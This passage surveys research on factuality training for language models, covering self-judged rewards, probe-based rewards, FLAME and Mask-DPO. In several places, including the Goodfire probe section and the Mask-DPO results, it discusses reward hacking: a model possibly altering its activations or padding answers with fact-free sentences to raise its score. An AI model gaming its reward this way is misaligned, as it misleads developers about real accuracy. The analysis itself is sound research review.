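With the untuned judge, Llama-2 became less truthful on TruthfulQA. The test counts "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative, and truthfulness fell by about as much as informativeness rose. The model probably began to answer questions it had previously declined, and got many of them wrong. Two variants that ranked answers by their agreement with the model's other answers produced a similar drop in truthfulness, to between 44% and 45%. All of these methods raised the truthfulness of Llama-1, which started at only 30.4%.

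FactTune-MC does much worse here than in Tian and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used few training prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two methods would rank with more data.

The paper does not test instruction following. GPT-4 compared biographies for factuality, helpfulness, relevance and naturalness, and on all four it preferred those from the tuned method to those from FactTune-MC and the untuned version. The comparison left out the original model, and biography prompts contain few instructions beyond writing a biography. Zhang and colleagues leave chat models such as Llama-2-Chat to future work.

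### RLFH: the model's verdicts as rewards during training

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, used self-judgement in online reinforcement learning. In their method, RLFH, the current model writes an answer, splits it into atomic statements and judges each one against retrieved Wikipedia passages, so judging is closer to reading comprehension than to recall. The model labels each statement as correct, wrong or vague, with separate labels for statements that the answer hedged, and rates the statement's importance from 1 to 5.

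A program turns these labels into numerical rewards and assigns each one to the last token of its statement, so that the reward applies to that statement instead of the whole answer. With the settings for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a correct statement of the highest importance receives 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, and a wrong one receives −2.2 × 1.2 = −2.64. If these were the only terms in the reward, one error would cancel eleven correct statements, and the model would score best by saying almost nothing.

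A second reward, for informativeness, works against this. For each sentence it is 1.2 × log(1 + *s*), where *s* is the sum of the importance values of the sentence's statements (with a floor for uninformative sentences). A sentence with one highly important statement gets about 0.95. Ignoring the KL penalty, such a sentence raises the expected sum of the two rewards if its chance of being correct is above about 59%. A second statement of the same importance adds only 0.52 to the sentence's informativeness reward, so its chance of being correct must be above about 74%.

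Wen and colleagues trained their models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles. On held-out HotpotQA questions, Llama answered every question, and its correct statements per answer rose from 4.57 to 6.23 while its incorrect ones fell from 2.44 to 2.10. This is good evidence that it did not simply say less. The results on biographies are less clear. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's FActScore rose from 0.467 to 0.523, but it answered only 59% of the prompts, down from 73%, and wrote fewer correct statements when it did answer. Averaged over three test sets, the score rose from 0.639 to 0.686 for Llama and from 0.638 to 0.668 for Qwen.

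Both models could already follow instructions, but Wen and colleagues report no general benchmark results, so it is unknown whether training weakened that ability. They also compared a judge that changes during training with a fixed copy of the original model. Llama scored 0.686 with the changing judge and 0.675 with the fixed one, while Qwen scored the same with both. Letting the judge change did no visible harm, although each run made only one pass through the data. Wen and colleagues warn that a model relying on self-verification alone could produce errors and approve them in a way that people would struggle to detect.

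### Rewards from internal activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, may contain information about truth that is missing from its stated verdict. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to use this information to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. They work at Goodfire, which studies the internals of neural networks.

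The method uses probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims in Gemma's long answers by web search. One probe learned to locate claims, and another learned to estimate whether a claim was a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets the claim back in a separate context and chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether the retraction or correction dealt with the error. The reward is that estimate multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic.

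During training, the reward probes are applied to the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so that the model being trained can't raise its reward by altering its own activations without making better corrections. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of such evasion but say it might appear with longer training.

Most of the headline 58% reduction in hallucinations comes from interventions made while Gemma writes its answer. Inserting retractions and corrections into the answer reduces hallucinations in the rest of it, which contributes 35 percentage points. Another 13 points come from the errors that these interventions resolve, with the best of 32 attempts chosen each time. The trained model on its own hallucinates 10% less than the original, and this is the figure to compare with DPO or RLFH. It made almost exactly as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so the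 reduction did not come from saying less.

This is also the only one of these experiments with a broad check for side effects. The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many school and university subjects, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 72.3 to 73.0, and scores on the other eight benchmarks changed by a point or less. These measurements are a weak test, however, because the set-up captured only a fraction of what the model could do. The original Gemma scored 23.3 on the mathematics benchmark MATH in this set-up, compared with 83.8 in Google's report.

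Gemini also compared 1,000 pairs of long answers from the two models and preferred the trained one in 50.9% of cases, which is indistinguishable from an even split. The rubric covered completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy. This result, a kind of win rate on factual prompts, suggests that training did not change the general quality of such answers. Prasad and colleagues did not use IFEval or any other test of checkable constraints.

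In one comparison, they had Gemma grade its own corrections from 1 to 10 and used those grades to pick the best of 256 attempts. Picking with a probe instead did nearly 15 percentage points better. Having a model grade itself therefore seems to recover only part of the information in its activations, at least for a model of this size. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) extends the use of internal signals to systems that retrieve documents, with a reward based on the model's attention.

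### A false claim in 18 of 20 samples

A reward based on confidence is only as good as the link between confidence and truth. Suppose a chemist was born in Graz, but a model writes "Vienna" in 18 of 20 samples and "Graz" in the other two. Under resampling, the birthplace question scores 0.9. A true but obscure claim about her doctorate, on which the model's answers vary more, might score 0.55. Training would favour the biography with the false birthplace over the one with the true doctorate. Asking the model whether a claim is true may not help, since whatever makes it write "Vienna" so often may also make it accept "Vienna" as true.

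Suppose the reward for each birthplace is the model's own probability for it, 0.9 for Vienna and 0.1 for Graz, and β is 0.1. Fully maximising the reward objective would multiply the odds on Vienna by exp(0.8/0.1), or about 3,000, taking them from 9 to 1 to about 27,000 to 1. Real training stops well short of that point, but it moves the odds in the same direction. If the chemist really was born in Vienna, this removes the two wrong answers, which is how the method gets rid of guesses and slips.

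*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) strictly defines errors of this kind as cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that a substantial share of hallucinations in Llama and Gemma models came with high certainty even though the model had the right knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found the same pattern in instruction-tuned and larger models. This is awkward for Zhang and colleagues' method, which is meant for cases where the model has the knowledge but fails to use it.

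Zhang and colleagues measured how often the model gave a correct answer a higher p(True) than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. Untuned Llama-2 scored 79.8% on common-sense questions but was close to chance on medical exam questions (52.8%) and on TruthfulQA (51.3%), whose questions were chosen because many people believe the wrong answer. The researchers also read 100 false answers that remained after training with the tuned judge. These included claims that crossing paths with a black cat brings bad luck and that Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper had confirmed a link between vaccination and autism. They suspect that the model picked up such claims from its pre-training text.

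Using a model's activations may not avoid the problem. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored information, not whether the result is true. When a false answer comes from a strong association with the subject, the internal computation looks almost the same as for a correct one. The Goodfire probe could still separate hallucinations from supported claims very well on validation data if most of those hallucinations were guesses about unfamiliar subjects. On the trained model's own answers, the Goodfire system caught only 56% to 61% of hallucinations, but this figure doesn't show how many of the missed ones were confidently held.

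*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) trained models on reasoning tasks by rewarding their confidence, without using reference answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tracked several such methods during training and found that performance rose and then fell with all of them. Rewarding the majority answer at first worked as well as rewarding the correct one, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out problems dropped. Within a single problem, training strengthened whatever the model already preferred. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that further optimisation can make confidence less and less related to correctness. A developer working on mathematics can detect when accuracy starts to fall by testing the model on problems with known answers, but one working on biographies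 would need an outside fact-checker.

### Calibration and outside checks

This objection matters more if a model is confident in many of its errors. For *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected wrong solutions to reasoning problems, had a stronger model locate the false step, and asked the original model about that fact in isolation. The model then got the fact right in nearly 70% of the hallucinations. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, only about 11% of hallucinations reflected a gap in its knowledge. These results give some reason for optimism, because comparing several samples can catch errors that disappear when the context changes. However, the figures come from reasoning problems and might be quite different for biographies of obscure people.

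One reply to the objection is to train the model to be better calibrated. SK-Tuning, which does this, raised the share of correctly ordered answers from 51.3% to 59.0% on TruthfulQA and from 52.8% to 60.4% on the medical questions, but on both sets the judge still put the wrong answer first about four times in ten. Even perfect calibration would not remove the problem, because one in ten of the claims the model scored at 0.9 would be false and would have the same score as the true ones. Calibration would help most where it taught the model to distrust a whole category of claims, such as those about folklore.

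The other response is to bring in some outside evidence, which Hu and colleagues do with few extra resources. Their model compares each step of a solution with other solutions to the same problem, and solutions that reached the correct final answer count four times as much as those that did not. A common mistake therefore has much less influence if it leads to wrong answers. After training, the share of problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct made an error about a fact it knew fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. Some of that drop may be due to ordinary GRPO, which the method builds on. The method scored about 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO on average across seven mathematics and hallucination benchmarks, none of which tests instruction following.

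A biography has no final answer to check, so the evidence has to come from checking individual claims. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a more expensive verifier whenever the probe's confidence is low. That would save money, but the chemist's birthplace would never reach the verifier, because the probe's confidence in it is high. To find such errors, a developer has to check some of the highest-scoring claims. If 10 of 200 such claims were false, the developer could estimate that about 5% of all the highest-scoring claims were wrong, and could lower the scores in subjects where the errors clustered. False claims outside the sample would still earn a high reward unless they were in one of those subjects.

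## FLAME: measuring what factuality training does to instruction following

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on biographies or quiz questions and tested it on more of the same, so they could not show whether it had become worse at other requests. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Waterloo, Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, tested for this using the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. It is the main source for the claim that factuality training weakens instruction following.

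### The 7B pilot

The pilot covered only biographies. To get more accurate training examples, Lin and colleagues gave the pre-trained 7B model ten Wikipedia passages about each person, a set-up called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained the same model on these biographies to write without passages. For comparison, they separately trained it on biographies it had written unaided. Both training sets had ten biographies for each of 495 people, and the test covered 183 other people.

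The two DPO runs used different preference pairs. In one, as in FactTune, the unaided model wrote both answers, and the one with the higher FActScore was the chosen answer. In the other, the chosen answer was always a retrieval-augmented biography and the rejected answer was an unaided one. The claim counts in the table are averages per biography.

| Llama-2-7B | FActScore | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
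|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, unaided | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pre-trained, with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-augmented biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-augmented preferred to own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

DPO on self-generated pairs raised the FActScore to 41.6. DPO with retrieval-augmented biographies as the chosen answers lowered it to 23.5, even though those biographies were much more accurate than those the model could write without retrieval. After the retrieval-based DPO, the model made about 35 incorrect claims per biography, 11 more than after SFT on the same kind of text.

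The two DPO runs differ in more than the source of the chosen answers. When every chosen answer comes from one source and every rejected answer from another, the model can lower its loss by learning any regular difference between them, including style. A run with retrieval-augmented biographies as both the chosen and rejected answers, ranked by FActScore, would have separated this effect from that of the chosen answers' source, but the pilot did not include one. The SFT runs avoid this problem because they have no rejected answers, and in them the retrieval-augmented biographies did much less harm, about two points.

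### Why unfamiliar facts do harm

Lin and colleagues think the harm comes from training on facts the model has not already learned. Suppose the retrieved passages give the year in which a little-known footballer joined his second club. Training then makes a biography with that year more likely. Since nothing else the model has learned points to that year, it may learn more generally to include such years in footballers' biographies. When it later writes about another obscure player without any passages, it supplies a year that is usually wrong.

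Two other papers from the spring of 2024 support parts of this explanation, mostly with short questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first estimated which facts Google's PaLM 2-S model could already recall. They asked each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. If none of the 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

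The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a development set peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and their presence did almost no harm. The harm came with longer training. In a run with only unknown facts, the model answered 95.6% of the test questions it had reliably known before training if it stopped early, but only 55.8% once it had memorised the whole training set. Across all the mixtures, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula for test accuracy in per cent:

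$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the whole training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, a model that has fitted all the known facts and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. If it then fits the unknown ones too, its score should drop to 36.4%. The experiment covered only SFT, and Gekhman and colleagues left methods such as DPO to future work.

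Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model responds to unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that accompanied unfamiliar questions in training. In one test, the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the training set all had B or C as the answer. On unfamiliar test questions, the trained Llama-2-7B moved towards an even split between B and C, while on familiar ones it still favoured the correct letter. They found the same tendency with reinforcement learning. By this account, training a model on detailed biographies of unfamiliar people will teach it to write equally detailed ones when asked about other unfamiliar people.

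A newer explanation is that the damage is to the model's stored knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown ones. It stayed stable when they trained on known facts alone.

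To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught models which countries many invented places were in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million invented places, the city-like names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. If the harm came only from teaching the model to answer regardless of what it knows, the codes should have done as much damage as the names. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones with similar internal representations. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to say that Milan is in Greece too.

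Their remedy, self-distillation, uses a form of KL penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself. It cut the accuracy loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

Interference may not explain the FLAME pilot. Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions the model used to answer correctly, so they measure forgetting, not invention about people the model never knew. Compared with SFT on the same kind of text, the retrieval-augmented pairs in the pilot added 11.2 incorrect claims per biography but removed only 0.8 correct ones. The model seems to have kept most of its correct claims and invented many false ones, which is closer to the behaviour Kang and colleagues describe. The averages don't rule out forgetting, though, because some new correct claims may have replaced forgotten ones. DPO also has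 its own pull towards the reference model, but this didn't prevent the harm in the pilot.

### The baseline: a model that grades itself

Writing biographies is a limited test of instruction following, so Lin and colleagues moved to general prompts and the 70B model. As a baseline, they built an ordinary assistant using the method from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), in which the model grades its own answers and is then trained on those grades with DPO. Yuan and colleagues reported that three rounds took Llama-2-70B past Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. The FLAME baseline uses one round.

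The baseline starts with SFT on 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a public dataset, each with the best human answer. Another 1,630 examples teach the model to grade answers. The model then generates four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions and grades every answer three times on a five-point scale. For each instruction, the answers with the highest and lowest average grades form a preference pair. Removing ties left 18,454 pairs.

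The grading prompt awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, organisation and expert knowledge. None of these criteria explicitly requires the facts to be right. The prompt tells the grading model to use "web search knowledge", but the model has no search tool. An answer with invented details could therefore easily get a better grade than a plainer answer without them.

### Separate treatment for factual prompts

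FLAME keeps this procedure but treats fact-based prompts differently. To find them, Lin and colleagues ask the SFT model whether each prompt needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" needs such knowledge, unlike "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon". The model classified 1,013 of the 3,200 Open Assistant instructions as fact-based.

For those prompts, the SFT stage replaces the human answers with ten answers from the pre-trained model. A pre-trained model doesn't follow instructions reliably, so each prompt is preceded by five similar instructions with their human answers. For a prompt about the history of coffee, these might include a request for a brief history of Duke University basketball. The model imitates the form of the human answers but has to rely on its own knowledge for the facts. All other prompts keep their human answers.

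In the DPO stage, every answer to a fact-based prompt gets the model's own grade for instruction following and a separate factuality reward, which is the answer's factual precision against Wikipedia. The answers with the highest and lowest factuality rewards form an additional preference pair, unless their instruction-following grades differ by more than 0.5.

Lin and colleagues discard a factuality pair if training on it would teach the model to prefer a much less helpful answer. For example, the most factual of four answers about coffee might be a single correct sentence with an instruction-following score of 2.3, and the least factual might be a full history with a score of 4.3. They would discard this pair, but they would keep it if the most factual answer were another full history with a score of 4.0. They kept 4,211 factuality pairs and also used 18,603 ordinary ones. Training draws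 equally on the two sets, so the model sees each factuality pair more than four times as often as each ordinary one.

The factuality reward is noisy. Lin and colleagues compared its ranking of answers by number of errors with a ranking from human annotations and found a Kendall correlation of 0.34. Ignoring ties, about two in three pairs of answers were ordered the same way in both rankings, where chance would give one in two. Using only the best and worst of four answers should help, but in some pairs the chosen answer is probably still the less accurate one.

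### The trade-off in the 70B model

The win rates below compare each model on AlpacaEval with FLAME's own baseline, the model trained with ordinary SFT and instruction-only DPO. The other columns are for biographies.

| Training of Llama-2-70B | Win rate | FActScore | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary SFT, instruction-only DPO | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
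| Ordinary SFT, factuality-only DPO | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Ordinary SFT, DPO on both | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| FLAME SFT | 29.1% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME SFT, instruction-only DPO | 50.4% | 46.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| FLAME SFT, DPO on both (full method) | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 66.2% | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Instruction-only DPO raised the number of incorrect claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0 and the number of correct claims from 21.1 to 24.6, so about 70% of the added claims were wrong. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained on proprietary data, had the highest win rate and the lowest FActScore.

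On the fact-based prompts from AlpacaEval, instruction-only DPO raised precision instead of lowering it, with the FActScore going from 38.6 to 41.6. The number of incorrect claims per answer still rose from 29.0 to 34.6 because the answers contained more claims.

Factuality-only DPO reduced the number of incorrect claims in biographies to 23.9 but won only 40.8% of comparisons with the baseline. The full method won 51.2% and had a FActScore of 47.9, compared with 42.3 for the baseline. Its biographies contained more correct claims than the baseline's and 6.5 fewer incorrect ones, so it did not achieve this by saying less.

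The full FLAME method removed most of the errors that ordinary preference training would have added, but its biographies still had slightly more incorrect claims than those of the ordinary SFT model (28.5 against 26.8). The pre-trained 70B model, after seeing five example biographies, scored 53.1, higher than any of the trained versions. Lin and colleagues suggest that this gap may be a form of alignment tax.

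Both of FLAME's changes contributed to the gain. On biographies, changing only the SFT data raised the final FActScore by 4.0 points, and adding only the factuality pairs raised it by 2.6. On AlpacaEval's fact-based prompts, the SFT data added 2.3 points and the factuality pairs added 3.4, while the two together added 7.1. A developer who could make only one of the changes would therefore have to consider what users ask for.

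### What "loss" means here

Lin and colleagues write that training like Tian and colleagues' improves factuality but degrades instruction following. Their most striking evidence is the factuality-only model's win rate of 40.8%. This is a rise of 13.7 points, not a fall from 50%, because the model started as the ordinary SFT model, which won 27.1% against the same opponent. Instruction-only DPO raised the win rate by 22.9 points.

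The loss is therefore relative to what ordinary DPO would have achieved. Factuality pairs produced about 60% of that improvement, even though Lin and colleagues chose them for factual accuracy and discarded pairs whose responses differed greatly in instruction following. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the result more accurately, as "less improvement". A direct comparison between the factuality-only model and its SFT starting point would have been useful, but their scores against a common opponent leave little doubt that the factuality-only model follows instructions better.

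When Lin and colleagues replaced the human answers for every SFT prompt with the model's own, the resulting model had a 48.1% win rate against the ordinary SFT model. This is the only case in the study where factuality training left the model below that baseline, rather than improving it by less. Its FActScore on biographies, however, rose from 44.7 to 48.5.

The fall may be due to chance. Lin and colleagues report no error bars and argue that win rates are not suitable for significance tests, but a win rate near 50% over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts can have a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, roughly the size of the fall. Likewise, the full method's 51.2% shows only that it is about as good as the baseline. The shortfall at 40.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

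If the fall in SFT is real, it may be avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. With standard SFT, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak, and the model scored 50.5% on AlpacaEval. With self-distillation, the drop was only 1.7 points and the score was 52.3%. Self-distillation keeps the original answers and limits how far the model drifts, so it doesn't need a classifier to decide which answers to replace. However, the model was much smaller than FLAME's, and the judge was different.

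Answer length complicates the comparisons. The table gives average lengths, probably in characters, for models that began with ordinary SFT.

| Training | AlpacaEval, all prompts | Biographies | AlpacaEval, fact-based prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 897 | 1,221 | 969 |
| Instruction-only DPO | 1,470 | 1,494 | 1,586 |
| Factuality-only DPO | 1,160 | 1,166 | 1,192 |
| DPO on both | 1,474 | 1,395 | 1,528 |

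On AlpacaEval, the factuality-only model's answers were about a fifth shorter than the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues showed that AlpacaEval's judge can strongly favour longer answers, and Lin and colleagues do not report length-controlled win rates. Length may therefore explain part of the gap between 40.8% and 50%. It may also explain part of the gain from 27.1% to 40.8%, because factuality-only DPO made answers longer than the SFT model's.

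Training on both kinds of pair barely changed the average response length on AlpacaEval, so length does not explain why that model kept up with the baseline. Its biographies were about 7% shorter than the baseline's, with 0.9 fewer correct claims and 4.7 fewer incorrect ones. Lin and colleagues observed that the model gave less detail especially about obscure people. In their example, the baseline writes ten numbered points about the actress Marianne McAndrew, many of them wrong, while the model with factuality training writes a shorter biography. The shorter biography is still unreliable, dating the 1969 film *Hello, Dolly!* to 1964.

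FLAME doesn't show the effect of adding factuality training to a finished assistant as the last step, because every DPO run started from an SFT model. Chen and colleagues later reported a larger fall in win rate after DPO.

### Training without the prompt classifier

A factuality score means little for a story. Wikipedia supports almost nothing in a story about a pig's journey to the moon, so a difference in score between two such stories is mostly noise. But a model trained on those scores might learn to write plainer stories.

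Lin and colleagues tested SFT without the classifier by mixing human and self-generated answers at random for every prompt. The resulting model had a lower win rate against the ordinary SFT model than FLAME's SFT did (47.6% compared with 51.2%) and a lower FActScore (48.4 compared with 49.5).

In DPO, making factuality pairs from all prompts raised the FActScore on biographies from 45.0 to 46.8 but lowered the win rate against the baseline from 51.7% to 46.8%. This is perhaps better evidence than the 40.8% that factuality training can harm instruction following, because the comparison changes only which prompts supply the factuality pairs. The biographies also became less detailed, with two fewer correct claims and five fewer incorrect ones.

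A finer filter made the model less factual. Some sentences in a factual answer don't need checking, and an opening such as "Of course." could distort the score, so Lin and colleagues had the SFT model pick out the sentences that contained facts and checked only those. The model made obvious mistakes, such as marking a sentence about the Commodore 128 succeeding the Commodore 64 as needing no check. With this filter, incorrect claims per biography rose from 30.3 to 36.8 and the FActScore fell to 42.9, almost as low as the baseline's. This may be because false sentences that the filter skips carry no penalty.

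Keeping the two scores separate seems to matter less than sorting the prompts. In another run, Lin and colleagues chose the factuality pairs by a weighted sum of the instruction-following and factuality scores, instead of the factuality score alone. The win rate was 50.1% rather than 51.7%, and the FActScore was 45.1 rather than 44.9. These differences are small and could easily be due to chance.

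### Limits of the study

FLAME's training reward and main test measure factuality in nearly the same way, as FactTune's do. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of reward hacking is unknown, and their study, unlike FactTune's, has no human count of errors. They also note that nobody has carefully validated FActScore outside biographies, although two of their three factuality tests use other kinds of prompt.

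The study measures instruction following only by win rate. It includes no test of checkable constraints, such as IFEval, so a model that ignored word limits but wrote rich answers might still have done well. On standard benchmarks, the full method scored slightly lower than the baseline, with 69.1 versus 69.3 on MMLU and 58.2 versus 59.3 on GSM8K.

Lin and colleagues considered only factuality and instruction following, and say it is uncertain whether a trade-off between the two would appear if developers used their approach in large-scale alignment. Their results give some reason for caution. Llama-2-Chat won 66.2% of comparisons with the baseline, so a model could match that baseline without being an especially good assistant. Training on the factuality pairs might harm instruction following more in a model that starts out better at it.

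## Mask-DPO and F-DPO: changing what the preference loss learns from

FactTune and FLAME rank whole answers, and DPO then treats everything in an answer alike. If the chosen biography has eight true sentences and two false ones, the loss rewards the model for making all ten more likely, and for making the true sentences in the rejected biography less likely. Ordinary preference data can have a worse fault, because a person or a judge model may have preferred a fluent false answer to a true one. Mask-DPO leaves the false sentences in chosen answers and the true sentences in rejected answers out of the loss. F-DPO reverses pairs in which the less truthful answer was preferred, and gives more weight to pairs whose answers differ in truth.

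### Masking sentences in the DPO loss

An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the prompt and the sentences before it. Its log-ratio in the DPO loss is therefore a sum with one term per sentence. The method in *Mask-DPO*, from a group at Shanghai AI Laboratory, keeps only some of these terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{i\in T_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}-\beta\sum_{j\in F_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}\right)$$

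*T_w* is the set of true sentences in the chosen answer, *F_l* is the set of false sentences in the rejected one, and *s*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before sentence *i*. Here are two made-up three-sentence answers to the question "What is a hei-tiki?", with made-up log-ratios.

| Answer | Sentence | True? | Log-ratio | Counts in Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | It is a Māori neck pendant. | Yes | +1.0 | Yes |
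| Chosen | Carvers usually make it from green stone. | Yes | +0.5 | Yes |
| Chosen | Only men wear it. | No | +0.8 | No |
| Rejected | It is a pendant from New Zealand. | Yes | −0.6 | No |
| Rejected | It has the shape of a whale. | No | −1.2 | Yes |
| Rejected | Its stone comes from Australia. | No | −0.9 | Yes |

In ordinary DPO the two sums are 2.3 and −2.7. With β = 0.1 the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. Part of that margin comes from the model becoming more likely to write the false claim that only men wear the pendant, and less likely to write the true claim that it is from New Zealand. Mask-DPO drops both terms, which leaves sums of 1.5 and −2.1, a margin of 0.36 and a loss of 0.53. Training can now lower the loss only by making the true sentences in the chosen answer more likely or the false sentences in the rejected answer less likely.

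The masked false sentence stays in the text, though, so if a true sentence follows it in the chosen answer, the model still learns to write the true sentence after the false one.

The sentence labels come from ANAH-v2, a model trained in earlier work to annotate hallucinations by comparing each sentence with a reference document. Its four labels are "no facts", "no hallucination", "contradictory" and "unverifiable", and Mask-DPO counts the first two as correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions. For each question, the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences formed the preference pair.

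### How much the mask adds

The group tested the model on 177 ANAH questions about topics that were not in the training set, and on 183 biographies, a task for which it had no training pairs. In the table, the ANAH counts are total sentences across the whole test, and the biography counts are average claims per answer.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ANAH: correct sentences | ANAH: incorrect sentences | ANAH: share correct (ANAH-v2) | ANAH: FActScore | Biographies: correct claims | Biographies: incorrect claims | Biographies: FActScore |
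|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4 | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| FactTune | 657 | 499 | 56.8% | 22.7 | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0 |
| DPO with ANAH-v2 labels | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4 | – | – | – |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6 | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4 |

Mask-DPO scores nearly 21 points higher than FactTune on the ANAH-v2 measure, but only 9 of those points come from the mask. The rest come from choosing preference pairs with ANAH-v2's labels instead of FActScore's, which raised ordinary DPO's score from 56.8% to 68.4%. The mask also raised the number of correct sentences from 447 to 548 and lowered the number of incorrect ones, as one would expect if ordinary DPO had been discouraging true sentences in rejected answers.

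The size of the improvement depends heavily on the scorer. The error rate fell from 50.8% to 22.5% when scored by ANAH-v2, which also produced the training labels, but only from 80.6% to 74.4% when scored by FActScore on the same test. The Mask-DPO paper takes the drop on both scorers as a sign that the model has not seriously exploited its reward, but acknowledges that it cannot rule this out. One possible way to exploit the reward is to add sentences that assert nothing. These are labelled "no facts" and count as correct, so they can raise the model's score, and the masked loss also rewards the model for adding them.

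The group's sample answer about the hei-tiki fits this explanation. Before training, the model wrote that the pendant is made of greenstone and that Māori women traditionally wore it, both of which agree with the reference document. After training, it left out both facts, called the pendant significant and sacred several times, and ended by saying it hoped the answer helped. This is one example, but the biography results show a similar loss of detail. Mask-DPO halved the number of incorrect claims but also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones. Its FActScore was only 1.4 points higher than that of FactTune, which kept almost all of the original model's correct claims.

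Training on the model's own answers also mattered. When another model, InternLM2-7B, wrote the answers in the pairs, the share of correct sentences reached only 59.4%. When Llama wrote the chosen answers with a reference document in view and the rejected ones without it, the share fell to 39.4%, about 10 points below the untrained model. This drop repeats the result of the FLAME pilot with a newer model, a different loss and questions on many subjects. The researchers suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused it.

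A developer with a limited budget would do better to cover more topics than to ask more questions about each one. Using a third of the training data in both cases, training on 894 topics with three questions each gave 65.0%, while 2,682 topics with one question each gave 69.0%. The group hypothesises that a model mixes up facts about neighbouring topics, and that correcting one topic also helps the model tell its neighbours apart. This is supported by a comparison of topics by their closeness to the test topics in Llama's internal representations. Training on the closer half gave 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the more distant half.

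Mask-DPO also argues that training changed what the model knows, not just which answers it favours. If the untrained model could already write the better answers, taking the best of many samples should close its gap with the trained model. The gap only narrowed, from 23 points with one sample to 13 points with the best of 256. But ANAH-v2 both picked the best samples and scored them, so a trained habit of writing sentences that ANAH-v2 accepts would leave the same kind of gap without any change in knowledge.

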